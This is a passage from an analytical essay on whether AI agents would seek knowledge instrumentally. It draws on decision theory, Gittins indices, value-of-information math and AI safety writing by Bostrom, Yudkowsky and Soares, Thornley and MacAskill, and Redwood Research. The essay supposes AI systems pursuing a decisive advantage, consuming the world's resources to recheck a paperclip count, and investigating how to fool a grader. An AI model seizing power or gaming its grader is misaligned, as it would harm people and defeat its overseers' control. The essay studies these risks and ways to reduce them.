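Tarsney proves that no scale that ranks every possible pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other nine then has probability 1/9. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine then has probability 1/12. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because 1/4 is more than 1/9. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

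Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, avoids this problem because no agent can expect to do better in any other position. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. If future AI systems operate in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can come close to controlling everything, he thinks convergence may predict relatively little about them.

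The average value of knowing what is behind unmarked doors grows with the number of doors. If each door leads to a different outcome and every arrangement is equally likely, an agent that learns the arrangement goes from no influence over the outcome to complete control. With independent uniform utilities, this raises expected utility by an average of 0.17 for two doors, 0.41 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. If learning the arrangement reduced an agent's utility by 0.4, only 4% of agents would choose to learn it for two doors, but more than 99% would for a hundred.

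The value of information still depends heavily on how an agent's utilities are distributed. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to 99 of the hundred outcomes and 0 to the last would give up at most 0.01 utility to learn what is behind the doors, because opening one at random already gives it a 99% chance of getting an outcome it wants. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest would give up as much as 0.99. But it needs to know only which door leads to that outcome, and after learning this it would give up nothing to find out what is behind the other 99.

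## Goals that can never be fully satisfied

An agent that wants a single outcome can stop learning once it knows how to get it, but one that wants as many paperclips as possible seems to have no such stopping point, because a better method would always let it make more. Arguments that AI systems will seek knowledge without end therefore tend to start from "unbounded" or "insatiable" goals. People use these words for three different properties, which affect the value of information in different ways.

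### Three meanings of "unbounded"

In decision theory, utility is unbounded if it has no upper limit. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips it makes has unbounded utility if any number of paperclips is possible.

Utility can also keep rising toward a ceiling without ever reaching it. Suppose an agent that runs a factory has a utility of 1 − exp(−output/1,000). More output is always better, but no amount brings its utility to 1. This agent and the paperclip maker both have an open-ended goal, meaning one that is never completed because more resources or better methods can always advance it.

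A goal may also last indefinitely even though extra resources soon stop helping. For example, someone may have to keep a room at 20 degrees for as long as the building stands, but once the heating works reliably, a bigger boiler doesn't help. Someone with this goal has a reason to keep checking the thermometer, but not to study thermodynamics.

### What a 1% improvement is worth

Suppose an agent could make a discovery that raised its output by 1%. The table shows how much utility three agents with open-ended goals would gain. Their units of utility are not comparable, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

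| Output before the discovery | Utility = output | Utility = natural logarithm of output | Utility = 1 − exp(−output/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

When utility equals output, the discovery becomes more valuable in proportion to the agent's output. With the capped utility in the last column, its value peaks at an output of about 1,000 and soon falls to almost nothing as output rises further. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, the discovery is worth the same at every output. So unbounded utility does not by itself make knowledge more valuable to an agent as its output grows.

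If the agents must give up output to get the discovery, all three would give up the same amount, however much utility each gains. At an output of 10,000, the discovery adds 100 units, so any agent that prefers more output to less would give up 50 units for it. This includes the capped agent, because the 50 units it gives up are worth even less to it than the small utility it gains from the extra 100.

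The shape of utility matters when research requires some other sacrifice, such as risking the agent's whole output. The agent whose utility equals its output would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 100 at any level of output. The capped agent would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 170 at an output of 1,000, but only 1 in 230,000 at 10,000.

### Why larger stakes are not enough

Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 1,000 changes only the scale, like measuring a room in millimetres instead of metres. An agent with enormous ambitions therefore need not value knowledge enormously, even if so much seems to depend on its choices.

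The Go/Stay agent turned down a test that was worth 16 units and required giving up 20. It would still turn the test down if every payoff and the amount given up were 1,000 times larger. Shrinking the payoffs makes the test less attractive only if the amount given up doesn't shrink too.

Bostrom uses the same reasoning in a footnote about discounting. He imagines an agent that gives exponentially less weight to resources the later it gets them, and whose expansion into space is limited by the speed of light. Discounting gives this agent no reason to stop expanding. The resources that a probe launched 100 million years from now would bring in are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources it would spend on launching the probe.

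Larger stakes strengthen the case for research only if the gain from knowledge grows faster than the resources needed to acquire and use it. This often happens with a method that an agent discovers once and can then apply to everything it makes. If finding a 1% improvement uses up 500 units of output, the improvement is worth finding once output exceeds 50,000 units. If the agent would also have to refit every machine, using up another 2% of output, the improvement would not be worth finding at any scale.

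Even when a discovery uses the same resources at any scale, later discoveries may use more. Suppose the first 1% improvement uses 500 units and each later one uses twice as much as the one before. An agent with an output of a million should make five discoveries and then stop, because the sixth would use 16,000 units and add about 10,500. With an output of a billion, it should make 15. An agent that needed only 1,000 units and already had them would make none. An open-ended goal keeps the gain from knowledge above zero, but the agent still stops when the next discovery would use more than it adds.

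### Bostrom's special case

Bostrom expects an agent to place a high value on cognitive enhancement in the special situation where it has "fairly unbounded" goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth and use the resources of space as it liked.

The two conditions have different effects. Suppose an agent has an output of 1,000, and a research programme would give it a 1% chance of a billion. If its utility equals its output, the programme is worth about 10 million units, so the agent would give up all its output for that chance. The capped agent would give up only about 10 units. The huge prize is worth much more than a modest one only if the agent's goals are fairly unbounded.

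If an agent has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, knowledge could help it achieve a much larger output. But if research could only raise an output of 1,000 by 1%, an agent whose utility equals its output would give up no more than 10 units for it, even though it would much prefer an output of a billion. Bostrom also notes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to invest in expansion, and that one that starts late may find the resources already gone.

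Utility can be "fairly unbounded" even if it has an upper limit, as long as it keeps rising steeply up to the largest prize the agent could hope to win. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill describe an agent whose utility levels off. Its utility is 1 − exp(−wealth/1,000,000), with wealth in dollars. The agent is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so in small gambles it behaves almost as if its utility equalled its wealth. Yet it would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of ruling the universe. Someone who saw only its small choices would learn little about how much it would risk for a very large prize.

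The special case is also temporary. The agent has reason to devote a lot of resources to acquiring knowledge while it might still win the decisive advantage. Once it has won or lost, it has to weigh the gain from each further discovery against the resources required, like any other agent.

### When utility has no limit at all

When utility is strictly unbounded, the value of information can be infinite or undefined, so unbounded utility does not necessarily give the strongest case for seeking knowledge.

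Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and hides the number of tosses. The agent may guess the number once. If it guesses correctly, it gets 2 units of utility for one toss, 4 for two, 8 for three, and so on. A guess of 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, and a guess of 2 has a 1/4 chance of winning 4. Every guess has an expected utility of exactly 1. But if the agent could see the number first, it would always win, and would expect

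1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no finite value, so the information is worth infinitely much and the agent should give up any finite amount for it. (The example is a variant of the St Petersburg game, a puzzle from eighteenth-century probability theory.)

A one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the number also has infinite value, because a billionth of an infinite amount is still infinite. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer a reliable way of finding out to a nearly hopeless one.

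Suppose the agent is also sure to receive a prize that pays out on the same scale, without having to guess. Its expected utility is then infinite whether or not it gets any information. The value of any information, even a report about tomorrow's weather, is undefined because it is the difference between two infinite quantities. If every act leaves some chance of such a prize, and no equally large losses are possible, the agent cannot rank its acts by expected utility.

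An upper limit removes the problem. If no prize in the guessing game can exceed 2²⁰ units (about a million), seeing the number is worth 20 units, and if the limit is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), it is worth 40. Bostrom's looser condition is therefore a better premise than strictly unbounded utility, since it at least lets us predict how much the agent will give up to see the number.

### Would training or competition produce such goals?

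Researchers disagree about what goals future AI systems will have. *What goals will AIs have?* sets out rival hypotheses about systems that developers train by rewarding good results on tasks of many lengths.

Many valuable tasks have no maximum score, which is one reason to expect open-ended goals. Thornley and MacAskill expect training to include more tasks with degrees of success, such as writing an accurate report or running a profitable business. They also think that making scientific discoveries or running a business requires caring about more than the immediate future. They call an AI ambitious if it assigns high utility to large quantities of resources, and they accept that training may make AIs more ambitious.

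Still, a reward that rises with profit does not guarantee that the trained system will want unlimited profit. It might learn to do each assignment well and then stop. The opposite can also happen, as in an experiment Thorstad describes. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

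Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a vast range of human writing will make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model understood the competing considerations, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would pursue over weeks of work when nobody asks it the moral question directly.

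Competition might favour open-ended goals even if training seldom produces them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems whose main goal is to do well by the standards that training rewards. If one running copy of such a system adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass that goal on to other copies. This is plausible, but it requires ambitious copies to arise and then influence the others without the developers stopping them.

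An agent with a modest goal can also have a reason to learn if it has rivals, because it may need to keep up with them to protect what it has. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence without serious rivals would have no such reason to develop technology. An agent that learns only to defend itself can stop learning when the threat ends.

### One insatiable preference among many

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with complicated preferences will probably never be satisfied. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Their wish to improve the world has no such limit, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. In the same way, an AI with many preferences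 needs only one insatiable preference to have a use for all the resources it can get. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that doubt about whether a goal has been achieved could have the same effect.)

The reasoning is valid, but it leaves open how much the AI would give up for that one preference. Suppose we add a tiny insatiable part to the capped agent, so that its utility is

1 − exp(−output/1,000) + output/1,000,000,000

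Suppose also that making the 1% discovery would require breaking a rule, and that the agent dislikes breaking it as much as losing 0.005 units of utility. At an output of 1,000, the discovery is worth about 0.0037, so the agent follows the rule. It continues to do so until its output reaches about 500 million, when the insatiable part alone makes the discovery worth 0.005.

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a superintelligence that can reach the resources of the universe, and at that scale even a tiny insatiable preference can dominate. If an AI system has a limited budget and many other aims, the same preference might make no visible difference to how much the system investigates.

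In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026), Alex Mallen considers preferences that are easier to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from a grader. Developers could give it that score as long as they did not catch it behaving dangerously. Mallen compares this to hunger. Almost anyone might lie or steal to eat, but a good person can satisfy hunger without doing either. An AI that was sure of a high score would also have less reason to investigate how to fool the grader.

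Mallen accepts that this would not satisfy an ambitious preference. If 90% of an AI's motives were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious, satisfying the easy ones could leave the ambitious ones driving most of its behavior. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried his procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, and he was unsure how far to believe it. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that one ambitious preference can matter a great deal. He disagrees with them more about how likely it is that developers can build useful systems in which such preferences are absent or weak.

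### Designing AI systems that can have enough

Thornley and MacAskill loosely describe AI companies' current aim as getting systems to follow instructions within constraints. Many instructions have a natural endpoint. A system whose only goal is to fix a particular bug has no use for further research once the bug is fixed. An instruction to run a business has no such endpoint, but a budget or deadline can still limit how much money or time the system puts into learning.

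*Satisficing* means settling for an option that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models with SITAlign, a method that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above acceptable thresholds. It works while the model is producing its answer and requires no retraining. In experiments where GPT-4 compared the results, it favoured SITAlign over the standard methods. Since the main objective has no threshold, the method would not turn an open-ended goal into one that can be completed, but it could limit how far a system sacrificed its other objectives for that goal.

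Thornley and MacAskill propose changing the shape of the utility function instead. They would train AI systems to value resources at roughly 1 − exp(−wealth/100), which is the same capped curve with a smaller scale. More money would always be better, so the goal would still be open-ended. But the system would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. It would pay only about $1 for research whose sole benefit was a 1% chance of such control, which removes the first half of Bostrom's special case.

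The system would still value ordinary information as it grew richer. With this kind of utility, extra wealth shrinks the value of every fixed gain and loss by the same factor, so the system's choices between gambles do not depend on its wealth. A test that costs $1 and is certain to save $2 is worth buying at any level of wealth.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil this attitude in two Qwen models and two Gemma models. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and gave them to a copy of each model. They then trained the original model, which did not see the descriptions, to respond as the copy did. In one test question, the first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. An agent with the target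 attitude would choose the first option, although its average gain is about $14,000, compared with about $679,000 for the second.

The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, but the results varied. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained directly on questions in the original format did so only 46% to 57% of the time. With the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. All these choices were hypothetical, so they don't establish how a model would act if it could really gain enormous resources. The training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, which could weaken another reason to seek knowledge, namely that it might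 be useful later.

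## Long horizons and decisions not yet foreseen

Information may be worth acquiring if it helps with many decisions, even if it wouldn't be worth acquiring for one. An agent with a distant goal will make many choices on the way, and what it learns today may improve any of them. This gives it a reason to learn that an agent with a single choice doesn't have.

### Using one result many times

Suppose the 80% test from the Go/Stay example costs 1,000 units. The agent expects to gain only 16 units from using it on a single decision, so it shouldn't buy the test for that decision alone. But suppose the agent will face the same decision repeatedly, under the same conditions, and won't see any of the payoffs until the end. One test result then adds an average of 16 units to every decision. The total gain is 992 units over 62 decisions and 1,008 over 63, so the test is worth buying if the agent will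 face at least 63 decisions.

If the decisions go on forever and the agent has a discount factor of γ, the result is worth

16/(1 − γ)

The value of the result reaches 1,000 when γ is 0.984. At 0.98, the result is worth only 800, and the agent should decline the test even though it could use the result forever.

Reusing a result multiplies its value only when all the decisions depend on the same fact. If conditions varied independently from one decision to the next, the agent would need a new test each time and should never buy one.

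Even when reuse makes a result very valuable, the agent may not need to spend much to get it. As with Heesen's scientist, much higher stakes justify only a few more tests if the tests are good. With a million decisions ahead, the agent should buy tests at 1,000 units each until one result leads by eight. This takes about 13 tests on average, so the agent spends about 13,000 units to gain nearly 30 million.

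Health economists make the same kind of calculation to judge whether more medical research is worthwhile. *A lesson in business* explains that they multiply the value of perfect information for one person by the number of people who could benefit and the number of years. The result, called the population value of perfect information, is the most a health service should spend on settling the question.

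*An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* does this for online programmes that help people with obesity change their diet. It assumes 308,000 new cases of obesity a year in the UK. If the health service will pay £20,000 for an extra year of life in full health, perfect information is worth almost £33 million over two years, or about £55 per person. The evaluation puts the maximum value of another trial at between £37 million and £170 million, but cutting the horizon to two years reduces this to between £8 million and £36 million.

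Analysts have to choose this horizon themselves. *A lesson in business* assumes that a scheme to encourage exercise at work will bring benefits for one year. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* assumes 50 years for supervised HIV treatment.

A large population adds little to the value of information if the choice is nearly settled. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* estimates the value of perfect information for 2.8 million Dutch patients over 20 years. If the health system will pay €20,000 for a year of life in full health, perfect information is worth more than €4.5 billion. If it will pay only €5,000, current evidence already favours rejecting the new technology, and perfect information is worth little more than €10 million, or less than €4 per patient.

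### Patience and untried options

In a bandit problem, where the agent can learn about an option only by taking it, the Gittins index measures how attractive each option is. John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed in 1974 that, when the options are independent, the agent can calculate each option's index separately and does best by always taking the option with the highest index.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, explains the index through a choice between a risky option and a safe one that pays a known amount in every round. The risky option's index is the safe payment that would make the agent equally willing to start with either.

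Suppose an option pays either 1 or 0, and the agent considers every chance of success from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first trial pays 0.5 on average, so an agent that cared only about that trial would prefer any safe payment above 0.5. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, calculated the index for agents that also care about later rounds. The table converts their discounted totals into payments per round.

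| Discount factor | Untried option | After one failure | After nine successes and nine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| *Average payoff of the next trial* | *0.50* | *0.33* | *0.50* |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the index of the untried option is about 0.87. An agent this patient would turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.85 per round to try an option that yields 0.5 on average. If the option turns out to be bad, the agent loses a few rounds' reward, but if it is very good, the agent can keep choosing it for a long time.

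Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, report Kelly's result that greater patience never lowers an option's index. Kelly also showed that a patient enough agent will prefer an untried option to one that has failed once, however many times the familiar option has succeeded. At a discount factor of 0.9, an option with two successes and one failure still has a slightly higher index than an untried one (0.707 versus 0.703). For normally distributed payoffs, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for a very patient agent, an option's index approaches its highest plausible average payoff, so the agent judges each unfamiliar option almost entirely by how good it might be.

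The last column of the table shows why this is not a lasting drive to explore. After nine successes and nine failures, the index at a discount factor of 0.9 is only 0.04 above the average payoff, and after 99 of each, it is 0.004 above. The index exceeds the average payoff because the agent is uncertain about the option, and trials reduce that uncertainty. The agent eventually chooses the same option every time, though not always the best one.

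### How much research a long future justifies

Singla (2022), in *Gittins’ Index Theorem*, describes a company that makes a profit of 10 units a year. It can put all its profits into research for five years for a 50% chance of making 11 a year from then on. The research costs 50 units and adds an average of half a unit a year, so it takes 100 years of production to pay for itself. If the company discounts future profits, it should do the research only if its yearly discount factor is above 0.990, equivalent to an interest rate below 1%. Bostrom similarly thinks that a superintelligent agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it discounted the future very heavily.

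Singla's company has to do five years of research or none, but an agent can often choose when to stop. Suppose it has N periods in all and spends the first n of them on research, during which it earns nothing. In each remaining period it earns 1 − 1/n, so more research brings it closer to a perfect score of 1. Its total earnings are

(N − n)(1 − 1/n) = N + 1 − n − N/n

After n periods of research, one more period loses the agent about 1 unit and gains it about N/n² units. The best amount of research is n = √N, where the loss and the gain are equal.

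| Periods in all | Periods of research | Share spent on research | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 81 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,801 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 998,001 |

As the horizon grows, the amount of research grows without limit, but its share of the agent's time shrinks towards zero. Discounting has much the same effect as a finite horizon. An agent with an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.999 should do 32 periods of research, close to the square root of 1,000.

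The square root comes from the assumption that twice as much research halves the remaining shortfall. The 80% test removes mistakes much faster than that, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. If research instead has no diminishing returns, so that after n periods of research each later period earns n units, the agent should spend half its periods on research, however many it has. A long horizon therefore favours some research in every case, but the share depends on how quickly the subject runs out of useful discoveries, which the agent's goal does not determine.

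In all these plans the research comes first, because an improvement benefits only the periods after it is found. Yudkowsky and Soares give an extreme example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by how tasty it is. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years, and the resources of a galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became infinitesimal, it would switch all at once to turning the other galaxies into the best kind it had found, and would eat nothing else until the end of time.

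They argue that this strategy would be optimal for an agent whose tastes stay the same and that doesn't mind repetition. They don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake. The agent uses a billionth of its resources for research. The √N model gives the same share if each galaxy has room for a billion periods of research.

For the first million years, this agent would seem to have an extremely strong drive to acquire knowledge, and nobody could tell from its behaviour that it would ever stop. Using up a galaxy would also harm anyone who lived there, even though the galaxy is a small share of the total. But the agent is only temporarily willing to give things up for knowledge, and after the switch it would give up nothing for another recipe.

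### Decisions the agent can't yet describe

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which decisions its knowledge would serve. Over a long future it will also face choices it can't describe now, and the knowledge that would help with them may look useless today.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed how the prospect of learning should affect an irreversible choice, in their case whether to develop wild land or preserve it. With numbers borrowed from the Go/Stay example, suppose that developing a valley now brings 10 units in the first year. The later years together bring either 100 units, with probability 0.4, or a loss of 50. Preserving the valley brings 0. Developing it now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 on average. An owner who waits a year gives up the first 10 units but learns how the later years would turn out, and can expect 0.4 × 100 = 40.

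The owner should therefore wait, even though development looks better than preservation both in the first year and afterwards. Without the prospect of learning, waiting would be worth only 10 units. The difference of 30 units is the quasi-option value of leaving the valley alone, which exists because development, unlike preservation, is permanent.

This is an argument for keeping options open. The information arrives without the owner investigating anything. Knowledge also gives an agent options it would otherwise lack, so the argument extends to learning, but only in some cases.

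Suppose an agent can give up 3 units to learn a fact now, and there is a 5% chance that it will one day face a decision in which the fact would be worth 100 units. The fact is worth 5 units on average, so learning it now is better than never learning it. But if the agent could also learn the fact when the decision came up, even for 20 units, it would give up only 1 unit on average (5% of 20), so it should wait. Most facts can still be learned later, unlike the valley, which nobody can restore once it has been developed.

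An agent does have reason to learn in advance if the evidence will disappear or if learning will take longer than the decision allows. A historian can't interview a witness who has died, and a surgeon can't start learning surgery when the patient arrives. Basic science and difficult skills often take too long to learn on demand, so a far-sighted agent may well study them before it has a use for them. It has much less reason to memorise tomorrow's train times, which it can look up when it needs them.

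### Learning which inquiries pay

A defender of the broader claim could argue that these calculations leave out the most valuable discoveries, because nobody could have listed their uses beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar argument, that a superintelligence would need something like human curiosity. A curious person notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason, and finds treasure. An agent that investigated only what it had a reason to investigate would have missed it.

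They answer that people already have a sense of what is worth investigating. You'd be very curious about a strange squawking in your bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding your hand still attached to your wrist in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions because they tended to be useful. An agent could learn the same pattern from experience and act on it without enjoying discovery. It might always investigate squawking, but check patches of ground only when that took little effort.

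The textbook formula for the value of information adds up the benefits of each possible answer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an agent could instead estimate how likely a whole kind of information is to be useful. If one strange noise in ten has led the agent to something worth 50 units, looking into the next one is worth about 5, even if the agent has no idea what it will find.

They also doubt that human curiosity is a very good guide. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor threw the lightning, and students today are often bored by the mathematical explanation, which is much more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that started out with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

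They make a good case that an agent can prepare for unforeseen decisions without valuing knowledge for its own sake, but their argument also implies that such an agent may make many inquiries with no visible purpose. They describe it exploring its surroundings at random, looking into minor anomalies, and setting aside time for topics that seem unimportant. This could look very much like curiosity, but unlike a curious agent, it would stop making a given kind of inquiry once that kind stopped being useful.

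An agent's record of past inquiries can mislead it, though. After a few failures it may give up on a useful kind of inquiry, as a bandit agent can give up on a good option. A record from one environment may also be a poor guide to another. An agent that expects to meet wholly new kinds of decision therefore has reason to investigate more widely than its record supports, but it can't use the formula to calculate how much more without a prior belief about what those decisions will be like.

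Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some AIs might seek information for reasons other than its calculated value. Language models, they say, may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do, and an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that such instincts wouldn't closely resemble human curiosity.

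### What long-range goals require an agent to know

An agent that can achieve many long-range goals must already know a good deal about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The agents in their theorem receive goals made up of sub-goals, which they have to achieve in order. The depth of a goal is the number of these steps. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the true probability P of any transition with an error of at most

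√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. An agent that can handle goals with more steps must therefore have a more accurate implicit model.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and sees which one it attempts. For instance, the agent might have to choose, before trying a move 100 times, whether to aim for at most 30 successes or more than 30. A competent agent will usually choose whichever is more likely. By raising or lowering the threshold until the agent changes its choice, the observer can estimate how often the move succeeds.

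Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need such a model if it only ever has to reach its goal with its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities, so the need for a world model comes from longer horizons.

However, the theorem doesn't establish that an agent sought the knowledge it has. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of randomly chosen actions. With longer records, they could achieve deeper goals, and the models recovered from their behaviour became more accurate. They knew their environment well because the researchers had given them the data. Language models likewise acquire much of their knowledge from text that developers collect.

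The theorem also requires competence at many different goals. An agent with a single goal, however distant, may not meet this condition, and could succeed by knowing only how to achieve that goal. Even a general agent can remain ignorant of rare events, because the bound allows large relative errors when P is very small. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needs to capture only the properties of the environment that matter for its purpose.

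Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. It also requires less generality from the agent, since the new proof uses only goals that combine two different sub-goals.

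The theorem does bear on seeking knowledge in one case. Richens and colleagues point out that in some domains nobody can learn an accurate model beforehand. To succeed at long tasks in those domains, an agent must do some of its learning while it acts. How much it has to give up to learn depends on whether its ordinary work already provides the evidence.

### Learning by doing, asking experts and changing conditions

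The Go/Stay agent had reason to pay 1,000 units for a test because it couldn't see any payoffs until the end. If it sees each payoff immediately, it learns everything about conditions by going once. The test is then still worth 16 units for a single decision, but only 8 in total for two decisions and nothing for three or more. With three or more decisions ahead, the agent loses nothing by going the first time, even if the test result is a fail, because what it learns will help with the remaining decisions. So a longer horizon can make a separate investigation less valuable, because it gives the agent more chances to use what it learns from its ordinary work.

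An agent may also be able to ask someone who knows. Suppose conditions now differ from one decision to the next. For 1,000 units, the agent could learn to judge them as accurately as the 80% test, or it could pay an expert 6 units each time for an equally good judgement. It should learn for itself only if it expects to make at least 167 such decisions. A long horizon therefore weakens the case for relying on experts, unless they charge very little. Experts can often do so, because one who serves a thousand clients could recover the 1,000 units by charging each of them one unit. Someone still has to acquire the knowledge, but it doesn't follow that every agent who needs it will try to.

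Finally, knowledge can go out of date. Suppose again that the payoffs stay hidden until the end. After each decision, conditions now have a 2% chance of being redrawn, with the original 0.4 probability of being good. The agent knows when this happens but not what the new conditions are. A test result then applies to 50 decisions on average and is worth 50 × 16 = 800 units, so the agent should never pay 1,000 for it, even with billions of decisions ahead.

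If conditions change more slowly, the agent may have to keep paying for information indefinitely. With a 1% chance of change, each result serves 100 decisions on average and is worth 1,600 units. The agent should buy a new test after every change, at an average cost of 10 units per decision and a gain of 16. If conditions never changed, it would stop after the first few tests.

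## When information costs the agent almost nothing

An agent needed dozens of decisions to justify a test priced at 1,000 units, but a single unimportant decision is enough if the price is low enough. If the Go/Stay payoffs are divided by 1,000, the 80% test is worth only 0.016 units, but the agent should still buy it at a price of 0.01. An agent with a thousand such decisions, all unrelated, should buy a thousand tests, spending 10 units on information worth 16. An observer would see it investigating constantly, even though none of the decisions mattered much and the total spending was small.

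### Counting a million paperclips

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known example of an agent that keeps gathering information because doing so takes almost nothing away from its goal. An AI system has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Although the goal is finite, the system may not stop after reaching it, because it can never be completely certain that it has. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. It has no other goal, so checking again always looks better to it than stopping, and it might turn more and more of the world into equipment for checking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives the example with only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the general problem "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts most resources into infrastructure for some goal and harms us by doing so.

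Suppose that success is worth 1 to the system and failure 0, and that it starts with a doubt of 0.001 about its count. If there is a mistake, each check has an even chance of finding it, and the system then puts it right. A check that finds nothing therefore roughly halves the doubt. The first check is worth 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and the nth

0.001/2ⁿ

The value of another check never reaches zero, so if checking doesn't reduce the payoff, the system never has a reason to stop. Now suppose each check reduces the payoff by a millionth of the goal's value. The ninth check is worth about 1.95 millionths and the tenth about 0.98 millionths, so the system stops after nine.

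| Price of a check, as a share of the goal's worth | Checks | Total spent | Remaining chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One millionth | 9 | 9 millionths | 1 in 512,000 |
| One billionth | 19 | 19 billionths | 1 in 524 million |
| One trillionth | 29 | 29 trillionths | 1 in 537 billion |
| Nothing | No end | 0 | Approaches zero |

Below a millionth, each thousandfold drop in the price adds only ten checks, so the system checks more but spends far less in total. Something similar holds for any single fact with a limited value, provided each check is worth no more than the one before. Every check in the second half of the series must be worth at least its price, so the system's total spending is at most about twice the value of that half. All the checks together can't be worth more than 0.001, so the second half is worth less and less as the series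 gets longer.

The system in Bostrom's story can use up the world's resources on checks because, once it has its paperclips, it has no other use for steel or land. If it cared even slightly about something else those resources could serve, each check would mean giving up something it valued, and it would stop checking.

Checking can also put the paperclip count at risk. A one-in-a-million chance that a check loses a paperclip without the system noticing would discourage checking as much as a utility loss of one millionth. Covering a continent with counting machines might start a fire or provoke people to interfere. These problems seem much more likely than a miscount once the doubt about the count is down to one in a billion. This is a good reason for an ordinary system to stop checking, but a weaker one for a system so powerful that nobody could interfere with it.

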